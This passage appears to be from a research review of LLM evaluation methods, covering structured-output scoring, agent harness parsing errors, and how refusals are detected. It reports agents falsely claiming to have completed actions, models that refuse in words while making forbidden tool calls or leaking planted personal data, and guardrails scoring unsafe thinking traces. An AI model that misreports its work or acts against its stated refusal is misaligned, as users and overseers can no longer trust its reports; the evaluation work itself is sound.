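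Lee and colleagues found that enforcement lowered scores by a further 1.6 points. This doesn't contradict the proof either, because two of their conditions fall outside its assumptions. They gave credit for correct answers even when the format was invalid, and they constrained the reasoning as well as the answer.

Verma's results are harder to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' finding that most of the accuracy loss comes from the request. On 200 GSM8K problems, asking for JSON raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 4.2 points and gpt-oss-20b's by 5.7, and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 3.4. Enforcing JSON then lowered their accuracy by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points, respectively. The request may have done so little harm because the problems were easier, since Fan also found only small effects on GSM8K. That doesn't explain why Llama-3.1-8B fell from 80.5% to 55.2% under enforcement.

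Nguyen and colleagues found the reverse on the same test with the closely related Llama3-8B, whose score rose from 42.1% to 71.8%. Their strict scoring explains the low starting point, but not Verma's large loss. The two studies used different software and prompts, so a loss measured with one setup doesn't reliably predict the result with another. An evaluator can measure the effect in a particular setup by running the model with and without enforcement and parsing the unconstrained answers leniently.

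### Four ways to let the model reason first

The studies agree much more about the remedy, which is to let the model reason before it has to give its answer in the final format. Evaluators do this in four ways.

The simplest is to put a reasoning field before the answer field. It needs only one response and repaired GPT-4o's score in Fan's test, but some models reason badly inside JSON. Nguyen and colleagues compared it on Last Letter with a second formatting pass and with constraints that start only after free reasoning. All three conditions enforced a four-letter answer:

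| Model | Reasoning field (%) | Constraint after free reasoning (%) | Second formatting pass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 2.0 | 71.0 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.8 | 65.2 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.6 | 76.4 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.9 | 92.8 | 91.6 |

Long schemas make the reasoning field less effective. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90.3% of Fan's test problems with a single reasoning field and 55.3% with the full nested format, though truncation caused much of the drop.

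A reasoning model can instead work through the problem in its thinking trace, before it starts the structured reply. In Lee and colleagues' tests, most of the gap between structured output and free text disappeared with thinking on. Thinking significantly raised the accuracy of structured output in 43 of 72 comparisons and significantly lowered it in 11. Part of that gain is a general benefit of thinking, which also helps many models in free text.

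A second formatting pass lets the model answer in free text, then uses another request to convert the answer to the required format. This significantly raised accuracy in 42 of Lee and colleagues' 72 comparisons and lowered it in two. It also works with closed models, but it roughly doubles the number of tokens. *Beyond the greenwash* used a schema-constrained second request to recover choices from reasoning models that had previously run out of tokens. Once those models could finish reasoning, 96% to 100% of their responses gave a usable choice. The study labelled each answer with the method that produced it, so readers could see how often the study needed a fallback.

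Like answer regeneration, the second pass can produce a new answer instead of converting the old one. With thinking on, Olmo3-7B's GPQA accuracy was 15 points higher after the second pass than in free text, a far larger gain than copying finished answers should produce. The free-text score was unusually low, at 31.8% with thinking compared with 43.3% without, perhaps because many responses ran out of tokens. If so, the second pass may have answered questions that the first left unfinished.

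The fourth method, a trigger token, keeps the reasoning and the answer in one response. The model writes freely until it produces a chosen token, which turns on the constraint. A badly chosen trigger can appear in the middle of the reasoning and cut it short. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) calls this premature triggering and reports trigger strategies that almost eliminate it. In the October study, the same researchers used the model's end-of-response token as the trigger. When the model produces this token, the software makes it write the JSON answer instead of stopping. This added fewer than 15 tokens per response.

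For a reasoning model, the token that closes the thinking trace is a natural trigger for constraining the output, but the model may never produce it. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) notes that a model which runs out of tokens while still reasoning leaves an empty answer. If a model skips the thinking altogether, the closing token never appears and the whole answer goes unconstrained. The study prevents this by requiring the first token to be either the one that opens the thinking or one that could begin a valid answer.

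## How agent programs turn responses into actions

On a question-and-answer test, a program that misreads a response records the wrong score. An agent's harness carries out the action it reads in the response, so if it misreads, it can send an email to the wrong person or leave a meeting on the calendar. The model then plans its next step from the result, so one misread call can spoil the rest of the task.

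### From generated text to a changed environment

Suppose a user asks an office agent to cancel the three o'clock meeting. The model looks up the meeting, then writes a call to a function named `cancel_event` with the meeting's identifier, E17. The harness finds the call in the response, reads the function's name and arguments, runs the function and adds the result to the model's context. The model can then make another call or tell the user that it has finished. Each step has its own typical error:

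| Step | What the harness does | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a call | looks for a marker or a tool-call field | treats a call as ordinary text, or the reverse |
| Parse it | reads the tool's name and arguments | rejects a call that a person could read |
| Choose among calls | decides which to run and in what order | runs only the first, or runs a rejected draft |
| Execute | turns the call into a function call, click or keystroke | performs a different action |
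| Return the result | adds the output or error to the context | returns it too early, or waits forever |
| Decide whether to stop | looks for a finishing signal or a step limit | accepts a claim that the task is done |

Errors like these occur in widely used software. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used bug reports to design a test of tool use. In one report, a model copied a user's typing error into a tool's name, which crashed the program that dispatches calls. In another, OpenAI's agent software froze when two servers offered tools with the same name. In a third, LangChain, a library for building agents, set no default time limit on requests, so a slow response could leave an agent waiting indefinitely.

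### Text formats and native tool calls

ReAct, a method from 2022, has the model alternate between reasoning, actions and the results of those actions. In its usual text format, the call to cancel the meeting would look like this:

```
Action: cancel_event
Action Input: {"event_id": "E17"}
```

The harness searches for these labels, much as an extraction rule searches for "Answer:". The format works with any model that can follow a written pattern. However, because the labels are ordinary text, a model that quotes an "Action:" line from a web page can accidentally trigger a tool call. The harness also has to stop generation after the tool input, because the model may otherwise generate a false tool result and continue from there.

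With native tool calls, developers train the model to write calls in a fixed format, usually marked by special tokens. The server then puts each call in a separate field, so the harness doesn't have to search the prose and can't mistake a sentence about cancelling a meeting for a call. Many current harnesses keep ReAct's cycle of acting and observing but use native calls instead of its text labels.

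Models still generate native calls as text, which the server can fail to parse. In another bug report that Zhou and colleagues cite, a model server returned malformed JSON and the tool call was lost. Such a loss is easy to miss because many harnesses treat a response without a call as the final reply and end the task, so the log looks as if the agent gave up.

### Tolerant and strict parsers

Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models, which had learned different ways of writing a tool call. Their parser therefore accepts many formats and tries them in an order that depends on the benchmark each task came from. These are some of the forms it can read, applied to the example:

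| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Python call in a list | `[cancel_event(event_id="E17")]` |
| The same with a colon | `[cancel_event(event_id:"E17")]` |
| ReAct lines | `Action: cancel_event`, then `Action Input: {"event_id": "E17"}` |
| JSON object | `{"tool": "cancel_event", "params": {"event_id": "E17"}}` |
| Query string | `cancel_event?event_id=E17` |

Scoring the call is much stricter than reading it. Fixed rules compare the tool's name and arguments with the reference, so a call can be marked correct despite an unusual format, but not if it names the wrong tool. The two steps are separate, like extracting and matching an answer on a question-and-answer test.

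The parser's tolerance is tailored to the models in the study. Zhou and colleagues attribute several of the accepted variants to particular models. The colon form, for example, came from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. If a new model wrote calls in another format, the parser couldn't read them until someone added that format. When the parser can't read a response in any format, it returns an empty list and the response counts as an omitted call, so a garbled call gets the same score as a response with no call.

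A strict parser can reject a call whose meaning is clear. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, ran a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters in a simulated office with twelve tools. In one task, the model correctly converted 88 kilometres to miles, then tried to save the result with this call:

```
write_file(path='reports/conversion.md', content=str(54.6806))
```

This is valid Python, and `str` turns the number into text. The environment rejected it, apparently because it accepts only literal values as arguments. The model made the same call five times and ran out of steps. A less strict parser would probably have saved the right figure. But the restriction is there for a good reason, because a parser that evaluates any expression the model writes would also let the model run code through an argument.

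### Running a draft that the model rejected

Tolerant parsing is riskier when a response contains more than one readable call. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied whether untrusted information influences an agent's choice of tools and arguments. They asked models for a single JSON object. Their parser removes any Markdown code fence and tries to read the whole response as JSON. If that fails, it takes the first JSON object whose opening and closing braces match, ignoring braces inside quoted text.

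The rule works well when a model adds a remark before or after its call. It fails if the model corrects itself. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a contract to Alice, and the model responds:

```
{"tool": "send_email", "arguments": {"recipient": "alice@oldfirm.example"}}
That address comes from an outdated note. The directory has a newer one:
{"tool": "send_email", "arguments": {"recipient": "alice@company.example"}}
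```

The response as a whole isn't valid JSON, so the parser falls back on the first balanced object and returns the old address. A harness that executed this result would send the contract to an address the model had explicitly rejected.

Liao and colleagues scored the actions without executing them, so no such email could go out. But a misreading of this kind would still count in their study as evidence that outdated information had determined the recipient. Such misreadings were probably rare, since the prompt asked for only one object.

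Taking the last object would fix this example but would fail on others, like any last-match rule. Rejecting a response with two conflicting calls and prompting the model for a single call is safer for a harness that executes actions.

### Correct actions that the harness changes

A harness can extract the right call from a response and still carry out a different action. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in computer-use agents, which work from screenshots and control a desktop by mouse and keyboard, by building a test application that records every input it receives.

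They first sent known actions directly to the virtual machine, without a model. Then they gave models simple instructions, such as clicking a coloured square, and compared three records: the model's response, the action the harness executed and the input the application received. If the model asked for the wrong action, that was a model error. If it asked for the right one and the harness translated it wrongly, that was a harness error. They found these harness errors:

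| Harness | Model's action | What the harness did |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | scroll down by five wheel clicks | scrolled up by 600 |
| Gemini | press F5 or Page Down | typed the key's name as text |
| Qwen3.5 | middle-click | nothing |
| Qwen3.5 | click while holding Ctrl | released Ctrl before clicking |
| Qwen3.5 | move the pointer, then scroll or drag | only moved the pointer |

The Gemini harness reversed the scroll direction and treated a distance in pixels as a number of wheel clicks. The scroll-direction test failed in all six repetitions before Aggarwal and colleagues corrected the harness, and it passed in all six afterwards. In a benchmark run, the error would have looked like the model failing to find the bottom of a page.

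The last row of the table shows an error in choosing among several calls. The Qwen3.5 harness ran the first tool call in a response and silently discarded the others. Many agents now send several actions at once. On 50 desktop tasks, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting averaged 19.9 actions in 7.1 batches per task. A harness that kept only the first action in each batch would have dropped about 64% of them.

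The one-action limit does little harm if the model is told about it. Aggarwal and colleagues also ran Astra in a setting that rejected any request with more than one action. It scored 91.6%, the same as before, but took 183 seconds per task instead of 127. Astra could adapt because it received the rejection, whereas a model in the Qwen3.5 harness would continue as if it had dragged the object.

Errors can also occur below the harness, in the software that passes inputs to the virtual machine. Of 94 supported actions, 11 failed with a common setup. The software left out accented letters, replaced a shell variable with the path it stood for and typed ">" instead of "<". The last error could destroy data, because `sort > names.txt` overwrites the file that `sort < names.txt` would only read. After corrections, all 94 actions passed in all five repetitions.

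These tests cover actions and sequences of actions, not whole benchmark tasks, so they don't show how many tasks failed because of the errors. A reversed scroll would matter little in a task that fits on one screen but could make a task with a long document impossible.

### What the model sees after a call

After an action, the harness has to show the model what happened. Aggarwal and colleagues found that a harness can do this too quickly. Ordinary setups take two to three seconds to return a screenshot, which happens to give the application time to respond. A faster version returned screenshots in 2 to 28 milliseconds. In one task, Astra opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and asked for a second screenshot 5.8 seconds later. With the faster version, total time per task rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds, though the score barely changed.

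When a call fails, agent programs usually add the failed call and the error message to the context so that the model can correct its mistake. Gumaan measured the effect on six small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, that each had four possible calls to choose from. Adding a failed call and its error message to the context raised the average probability of repeating that call from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the increase came from the text of the call, not from the wording of the error message.

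The way the harness presents a failure can therefore change an agent's behaviour. Gumaan ran the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 24 office tasks with several versions of the harness:

| What the harness does after a failed call | Tasks solved (%) | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| keeps the call and the error message | 42 | 31 |
| replaces the call with a short description of the failure | 33 | 16 |
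| keeps the call but blocks the model from writing it again | 42 | 8 |
| deletes the failed step | 33 | 80 |

Deleting the failed step did worst because the model always chose its most probable next token, so given the same context, it wrote the same call again. Reducing repetition didn't help the model solve more tasks, but there were only 24 tasks, so a difference of nine points is two tasks. Larger models may also react differently to a failed call.

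Zhou and colleagues tested recovery from errors by replacing the result of the model's first call with an error message. One model with 3 billion parameters failed 808 times. It made a wrong call in 428 of these cases and no call in 380, often telling the user that the tool seemed to have failed and suggesting they try again later. A version of the same model trained on altered tasks failed 702 times. Based on the percentages in the paper, cases with no call fell to about 240, while wrong calls rose slightly to about 462.

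The scoring gives full credit for retrying with the correct call and none for giving up. This is reasonable after a temporary server fault, but one of the six error messages is for invalid or expired login details. In that case, repeating the call is unlikely to work and telling the user is sensible, so some of the omitted calls may have been good decisions.

### Agents that say they have finished

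A harness can end a task when the model calls a finishing tool, sends a message without a tool call, or reaches a step limit. None of these shows that the model did what the user asked. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that reports a flight it never booked. Gumaan's experiment found similar behavior in the small Qwen model, which sometimes announced that it had cancelled a meeting instead of calling `cancel_event`. In total, 18% of the model's actions were prose in place of a call. Gumaan counted a task as solved only if the simulated office was in the required state, so these announcements received no credit.

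An evaluator who records both the final message and the state of the environment can separate four outcomes:

| | Requested change made | Requested change not made |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent says it succeeded** | success | false claim of completion |
| **Agent says it failed** | unnoticed success | acknowledged failure |

A score based only on the environment doesn't distinguish between the two outcomes in the right-hand column, although a user would much rather hear about a failure than receive a false confirmation. A score based only on the final message doesn't distinguish between the two in the top row. An unnoticed success can happen when a server carries out a request but its confirmation never arrives. If the agent then retries, it may issue a refund twice. A model can also refuse a request in its reply but call the tool anyway.

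In *FROM EVIDENCE TO ACTION*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) count an action that produces the right final state as correct only if the agent first obtained the evidence for it. Suppose an agent refunds a duplicate charge of $49.99 after looking up a different charge for the same amount. The refund may be correct, but the case counts as a failure because the agent never checked the charge it refunded.

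Lin and colleagues' benchmark also has 175 cases in which the agent should investigate and then take no action. An agent can't pass these cases by doing nothing, so a harness that loses all of a model's calls can't make the model look cautious. Lost calls would raise the score in an evaluation that rewards inaction alone.

### The same model in two harnesses

The choice of harness can affect a score even when every action is translated correctly. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on the same 50 desktop tasks through a direct connection and through Codex, OpenAI's agent harness. At low reasoning effort, it scored 61.8% with the direct connection and 75.6% with Codex. At medium effort, it scored higher with the direct connection, 75.6% compared with 67.6%. A gap of eight points is about four tasks, so part of the reversal could be chance.

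In a broader comparison, Lin and colleagues ran five models on 656 cases. They ran each model both in a harness associated with its developer and in a shared ReAct agent built with Inspect. The table shows the percentage of cases each model got right over three runs.

| Model | Own harness: all cases | Inspect: all cases | Own harness: no action needed | Inspect: no action needed | Own harness: one action needed | Inspect: one action needed |
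|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.2 | 63.4 | 63.4 | 58.9 | 60.3 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.4 | 61.0 | 65.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.0 | 57.5 | 49.1 | 56.0 | 61.1 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 66.0 | 63.9 | 72.6 | 67.4 | 58.8 | 60.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.7 | 41.0 | 34.3 | 44.0 | 32.1 | 31.3 |

Four of the five models did better overall in their own harness. DeepSeek's totals were close, at about 166 successes out of 306 in its own harness and 163 in Inspect, but they concealed larger changes. In Inspect, it scored 6.9 points higher on cases where it should not act and 11.5 points lower on cases where it should act once. These changes nearly cancel out because there are more cases of the first kind. The pattern is consistent with DeepSeek acting less readily in Inspect, though incomplete investigation can cause failures in both kinds of case.

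In 86 cases, the model didn't have to execute any actions, only judge whether a proposed one should go ahead, be blocked or wait. GLM-5.2 judged 97.7% correctly in its own harness and 77.9% in Inspect. Lost or altered actions can't explain that gap. The harnesses may have prompted the model differently, or one may have parsed its decisions less reliably.

A small detail in the prompt can also distort a comparison of harnesses. Gumaan's first version showed the model a short example dialogue with speaker labels. Models copied the "you:" label into their replies, and the parser rejected the calls that followed it. This happened more often with some harnesses than with others, so the results partly measured how often models copied a label. Gumaan removed the labels from the example, made the parser ignore any label at the start of a reply, and reran the experiment.

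### Who is responsible for a format error

Gumaan argues that a harness shouldn't count a chat model's formatting habit as a failure to use tools. The copied "you:" label supports this view. The prompt caused the error, and the intended call was clear. A small change made the parser ignore the label, which fixed the error without changing the model's ability to choose the right tool.

The opposing view is that an agent has to work with the software it is given. If the model ignores the format specified in its instructions, the meeting stays on the calendar even if a person could have understood the call. Liao and colleagues take this approach and count malformed output as incorrect. An evaluation with a very tolerant parser could also overstate how well a model will do in a product with a strict one.

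A tolerant parser is fairer for comparing how well models choose tools, provided that the evaluator reports how many calls the parser accepted that a strict one would have rejected. To predict how an agent will do in a particular product, an evaluator should use that product's parser and count its rejections as failures. Running both parsers on the same saved responses shows how many calls fail only because of their format. It can't show how a whole task would have ended, because a rejected call changes what the model sees afterwards.

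Neither view justifies blaming the model when it wrote a valid call and the harness did something else, but the usual records can hide such cases. Lin and colleagues count the agent's errors as failures and report infrastructure failures separately, and they had no infrastructure failures. But a reversed scroll produces no error message, so an evaluator would normally record it as the agent's mistake. Finding it requires a test like Aggarwal and colleagues', which compares the requested action with the one the application received.

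Responsibility is also clear for some of the errors in Gumaan's experiment. When the model announced a cancellation without calling the tool, the model was at fault, and a parser that turned the announcement into a call would add an action the model never took. Another 5% of the model's actions were calls cut off by a 32-token limit, which Gumaan accepts was a fault of the experiment. Responsibility for the rejected `str(54.6806)` is less clear because it depends on the instructions. The model broke a rule if they required arguments to be literal values, but not if they only asked for a Python call.

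## Deciding whether a model refused or complied

The small Qwen model in Gumaan's experiment sometimes reported a cancellation it hadn't made. Safety evaluators look for the reverse, a model that refuses a request in its text but carries it out anyway. They may miss this, depending on which part of the response they judge.

Suppose an office assistant has instructions not to tell Dana about a surprise party, or to open the file of plans when Dana is asking. Dana asks what is happening on Friday. The assistant opens the file, notes in its thinking trace that the party starts at six in the garden and that Dana mustn't find out, and replies, "I'm sorry, I can't tell you that."

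| Part judged | What it contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | an apology and a refusal | refused |
| Tool calls | a call that opens the forbidden file | broke the instructions |
| Thinking trace | the time and place of the party | depends on who can read it |

An evaluator can tell from the reply alone whether it told Dana about the party, but also needs the record of tool calls to check whether the assistant followed its instructions.

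### Searching for refusal phrases

The cheapest way to detect a refusal is to search the reply for phrases such as "I can't" or "I'm sorry". This kind of rule goes wrong in much the same ways as the extraction rules for answers. Here is what a rule that looks for "I can't" would make of four possible replies to Dana:

| Reply | Rule's verdict | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't discuss that." | refusal | refused |
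| "I can't discuss that. But bring a coat on Friday, because the garden gets cold." | refusal | gave away the plan |
| "I can't wait for you to see the garden on Friday!" | refusal | gave away the plan |
| "Some surprises are worth waiting for." | no refusal | declined to give details |

The second reply is a refusal followed by compliance. A rule that stops at the first refusal phrase will always get this case wrong.

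*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes a phrase detector with three thresholds. The strict threshold counts only strong refusals such as "I cannot". The default also counts softer wording and mentions of a policy, and the lenient one counts any sign of refusal, including hedging. "Party plans are confidential" would probably count as a refusal under the default threshold but not the strict one, and "I'm not sure I should say" would probably count only under the lenient one. The paper doesn't give separate results for the three thresholds.

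Their test for a safe reply also requires that the reply contain none of the personal data they had planted in the tools' results. A similar check for "Friday" and "garden" would catch the second and third replies to Dana. Such a check works only when the evaluator knows in advance what the reply must not reveal.

As a check on the phrase detector, GPT-5.2 classified a subset of the replies, and the two agreed on 97.1%. In 135 of the 140 disagreements, GPT-5.2 labeled the reply a refusal and the detector did not, so the detector probably undercounts refusals. GPT-5.2 was also one of the models under test.

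### Asking a judge model

A judge model can consider what follows an opening apology, but the evaluator still has to define what counts as a refusal. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 5 as the judge. The study counted a full answer with a disclaimer as compliance, and did not count an empty response, or one with only a tool call, as a refusal. A second judge, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 97.4% of the labels on 538 responses, though two models from the same developer may make the same mistakes.

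In one of Gupta and colleagues' transcripts, Llama-3.1-70B warned that accessing sensitive client details without authorisation wasn't allowed, asked the user to confirm that they had authorisation, and called the tool in the same turn. The researchers labelled this compliance because the model stated a condition but never declined. A lenient phrase detector could easily have counted the warning as a refusal.

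Other studies define refusal differently. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) counts a reply as a refusal only if the model objects that the request is harmful or not allowed, so "I can't open that file because the server is down" wouldn't qualify. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) had four classifiers vote on each reply and required three votes for a refusal, so a tie counts as compliance.

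A response that doesn't refuse may be vague or useless rather than harmful, so some evaluators measure harm separately. Nawal and colleagues had GPT-4o score responses from 1 to 5 and counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. Among responses that followed a tool call, the average harm rate over seven models was 74.5%. Raising the cut-off to 4 lowers that average to 59.5% and lowers Llama-3.2-3B's rate from 51.1% to 17.9%. Most of the Llama responses counted as harmful at the original cut-off therefore scored 3. They engaged with the request, but the scoring guide describes such responses as not glaringly inappropriate.

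### Refusing in words while calling a forbidden tool

Cartagena and Teixeira's GAP benchmark, from February 2026, scores a model's words and actions in the same run. It tests six models as agents in medicine, finance, education, employment, law and computing infrastructure. The simulated tools return invented records. Of the 17,420 runs, 13,533 contain a request for something the agent should not do, and the other 3,887 contain a legitimate request.

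For each run x, F(x) is the set of forbidden tool calls that the model attempted. The benchmark then defines:

- **tool-call-safe:** F(x) is empty.
- **text-safe:** the final reply contains a refusal and none of the planted personal data.
- **GAP:** the run is text-safe but not tool-call-safe.
- **LEAK:** the run is not tool-call-safe, and the reply contains planted personal data.

A harmless reply doesn't count as "text-safe" unless it refuses. No run can be both a GAP and a LEAK, because a GAP requires the personal data to be absent from the reply and a LEAK requires it to be present.

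The runs also differed in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. A neutral version told the model to use its tools to help. A safety-reinforced version added that it should check that a request was authorised before calling any tool, and a tool-encouraging version told it to call tools proactively. The table gives percentages of the runs with harmful requests, about 750 for each model and prompt:

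| Model | Safety-reinforced: forbidden call | Safety-reinforced: GAP | Tool-encouraging: forbidden call | Tool-encouraging: GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 1 | 26 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 7 | 84 | 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 43 | 5 | 76 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 62 | 7 | 50 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36 | 6 | 75 | 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 40 | 4 | 85 | 8 |

With the safety-reinforced prompt, models both refused in words and made a forbidden call in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs, or about 5%. Every model did this at least once. Missing safety instructions therefore can't be the whole explanation.

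The rules for forbidden calls also wrongly flagged 147 runs with legitimate requests (3.8% of such runs), and 92 of these were DeepSeek's. In one, DeepSeek looked up the setting the user asked about, then requested the entire configuration.

### A gap of zero

A model that always makes the forbidden call and never refuses has a GAP rate of zero. DeepSeek had the lowest GAP rate with the tool-encouraging prompt, 1%, although it made a forbidden call in half of its runs. The published rates imply that fewer than 5% of those runs ended in a text-safe refusal, so there were few refusals for its actions to contradict.

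The GAP rate is the product of two other rates:

GAP rate = share of runs that are text-safe × share of those with a forbidden call

For GPT-5.2 with the tool-encouraging prompt, 266 of about 756 runs were text-safe, but 211 of those 266 included a forbidden call. This contradiction occurred in 79% of text-safe runs and 28% of all runs. The 79% is the better measure of how far to trust a refusal from this model. Neither percentage gives the total number of forbidden calls, which Cartagena and Teixeira treat as their main safety measure.

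That measure has a weakness too, because a model that never uses a tool gets a perfect score. With the neutral prompt, Claude called no tool in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models made a forbidden call in 76% to 89%. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mostly from avoiding tools rather than better judgment.

Calling no tool is often the right response to a harmful request, so an evaluator who leaves out runs without tool calls removes many of the successes and keeps the failures. To tell caution from passivity, the evaluator would have to check how often Claude uses its tools for legitimate requests.

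### What scoring only the last message does

Cartagena and Teixeira score the text only after all tool calls have ended, in the model's first message without a call. They ignore any refusal in an earlier message. This affects the count in both directions, as two versions of the party example show:

| Order of events | Last message | GAP? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant says "I can't open that file" and opens it in the same message, then closes politely | "Is there anything else?" | no |
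| The assistant opens the file, sees that it is about a surprise, and declines to reveal it | "I can't tell you that." | yes |

An assistant that refuses and then makes the forbidden call contradicts itself more plainly than one that makes the call and then refuses, which has made a mistake and then limited the damage. The benchmark counts only the second case. Cartagena and Teixeira describe the refusal and the call as simultaneous, but the refusal they score always comes after the call.

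They acknowledge that some of the 219 cases may be exploratory calls followed by a sincere refusal. They consider this less likely in the 167 cases where the model "made one forbidden call and stopped", but a model that looked, realised its mistake and stopped would leave the same record. Their better argument is that the call itself is the violation. The tools' descriptions labelled the data as sensitive, and a real query would have reached the database whatever the model wrote afterwards.

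Blocked calls may also have raised the count. In a third of the runs, software blocked forbidden calls and returned a denial, but the benchmark still recorded the attempts. The published rates imply about 1,000 GAP cases over all three prompts. Only 511 came from the two-thirds of runs without blocking, so the runs with blocking supplied about half. After a blocked call, a model has to tell the user that it can't provide the data, which a phrase detector may mistake for a refusal. The software also removed personal data from the tools' results, which may have turned some would-be leaks into GAP cases.

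### Two later studies with different denominators

Two studies from October 2026 report larger figures, up to 66% and 33.6%, but they measure different things.

Gupta and colleagues wrote each harmful request in three forms: one for a chat without tools, one for a model with tools, and a stress-test version with tools. Each of five open-weight models received 384 requests in each form. The researchers took the requests that a model refused in the chat form and measured the share for which it made a forbidden call in a form with tools. They call this share conditioned divergence.

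In the stress test, one model, Qwen3-14B, refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat, but when it had tools it made a forbidden call on about 190 of those 289 (66%). With ordinary wording, this rate ranged from 10% to 52% across the five models. The lowest rate was for Command-R-7B, which called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, though every one of those calls was forbidden.

A divergent case shows that a refusal in chat is a poor guide to what the model does with tools. It doesn't show a model contradicting itself, because the refusal and the call come from separate runs with differently worded prompts. Qwen3-14B's refusals in chat barely predicted its tool use in the stress test, where it made a forbidden call on 66% of the requests it had refused in chat and on about 74% of those it hadn't.

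Some transcripts do show a contradiction within one response, though even these can be ambiguous. Gemma-3-27B offered to demonstrate a search for privileged legal files, then wrote that it had only simulated the call and would not execute it. The log still contains the call, and Gupta and colleagues counted it as forbidden. They recorded calls without running them, but an ordinary harness would have run the search. It is hard to tell whether the model made a real call despite writing that it wouldn't, or the parser mistook an illustration for a real call.

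Nawal and colleagues gave seven open-weight models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, 296 harmful requests that each included a web address, and a single tool that fetched the page. The models called the tool 1,274 times, and 33.6% of those calls appeared in the same turn as a written refusal. The share was zero for Mistral-7B, which made only 23 calls, and 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo-12B.

| Result | Refusal and call | Counted out of | Share |
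|---|---|---|---|
| GAP benchmark, safety-reinforced prompt | same run, refusal in the last message | all runs with harmful requests (about 4,500) | 5% |
| GAP benchmark, GPT-5.2, tool-encouraging prompt | same run, refusal in the last message | text-safe runs (266) | 79% |
| Gupta and colleagues, Qwen3-14B, stress test | separate runs | requests refused in chat (about 289) | 66% |
| Nawal and colleagues, seven models | same turn | harmful requests with a tool call (1,274) | 33.6% |

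Both percentages depend on the denominator. Nawal and colleagues' figure falls to about 21% when their cases are counted as a share of all the harmful requests in their study. The GAP figure rises to about 14% when its 219 cases are counted as a share of only the runs with a forbidden call, and this is the GAP figure most comparable to the 33.6%.

The calls also differ in seriousness. Fetching a public web page harms no one directly, and Nawal and colleagues accept that it can be appropriate even when the request is harmful, for example in content moderation. They therefore judged the answers too, and found harm that counting tool calls would miss. Mistral-7B called the tool for only 7.8% of the harmful requests but gave a harmful response to 67.2%, mostly without fetching the page.

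### Safety labels on thinking traces

A model's thinking and reply can differ in safety, just as they can give different answers to an ordinary question. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled the prompt, thinking and reply separately for 5,000 responses from two models and from versions of them altered to refuse less often. Three other models voted on whether each part was safe, and human labels on 1,000 responses agreed well with the result (a kappa of 0.84).

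46% of the thinking traces and 45% of the replies were labeled unsafe. These totals can be similar even if many individual traces and replies differ, because responses with an unsafe trace and a safe reply offset those with a safe trace and an unsafe reply. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) tested seven models and found that the thinking looked safe but the reply was harmful in 3% to 12% of samples.

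Wu and colleagues used their labels to test 18 guardrail models, which are classifiers that flag unsafe text. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a classifier catches most unsafe text and raises few false alarms. The average score was 75.8 for prompts, 70.5 for replies and 66.3 for thinking, although the best guardrail on thinking scored 84.3.

Some of the difficulty may come from the labels. The instructions to the labelling models list categories of harm but don't say how to label a trace that describes something harmful in order to reject it. The labels for such traces therefore depend on how each labelling model classified them, and a guardrail that classifies them differently scores lower.

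Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use much finer labels in *HarmThoughts*. They sorted 56,931 sentences from 1,018 thinking traces into 16 types, such as acknowledging a risk, inventing an innocent motive for the user and providing harmful technical detail. About 69% of the sentences were of harmful types, 8.5% were of types that resist harm, and the rest were neutral. Kakkar and colleagues chose only traces labelled harmful or partly harmful in an earlier dataset, so these shares don't describe thinking in general and can't show how often a model considers something harmful and then refuses.

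The same sentence can belong to different types depending on what follows it. "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution" is a sincere warning if the model then refuses, and an empty disclaimer if it goes on to help. A classifier given one sentence at a time can't distinguish the two, which may partly explain why finer labels are much harder to assign. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, scored above 0.85 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when separating only harmful from safe sentences, but about 0.5 or less on all 16 types. Two other methods that read internal states scored lower on both tasks. A small model trained on the dataset reached 0.64.

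Those scores depend on labels that Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned to the full dataset, after people had labelled 691 sentences. Kakkar and colleagues report similar proportions of each type in the human-labelled and model-labelled sets. That is weak evidence that the individual labels are correct, because a labeller can get the proportions right while mislabelling many sentences.

Ri and colleagues gave safety labels only to the reply, not the thinking, then studied how much the thinking had affected the reply in four open-weight models. A simple classifier could use a model's internal state at the first token of its thinking to predict whether the reply would refuse. Given one refusal and one compliant response to compare, it correctly identified the refusal 84% to 95% of the time. When the researchers cut off the thinking after a fifth of its length and generated several replies, most already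 agreed with one another.

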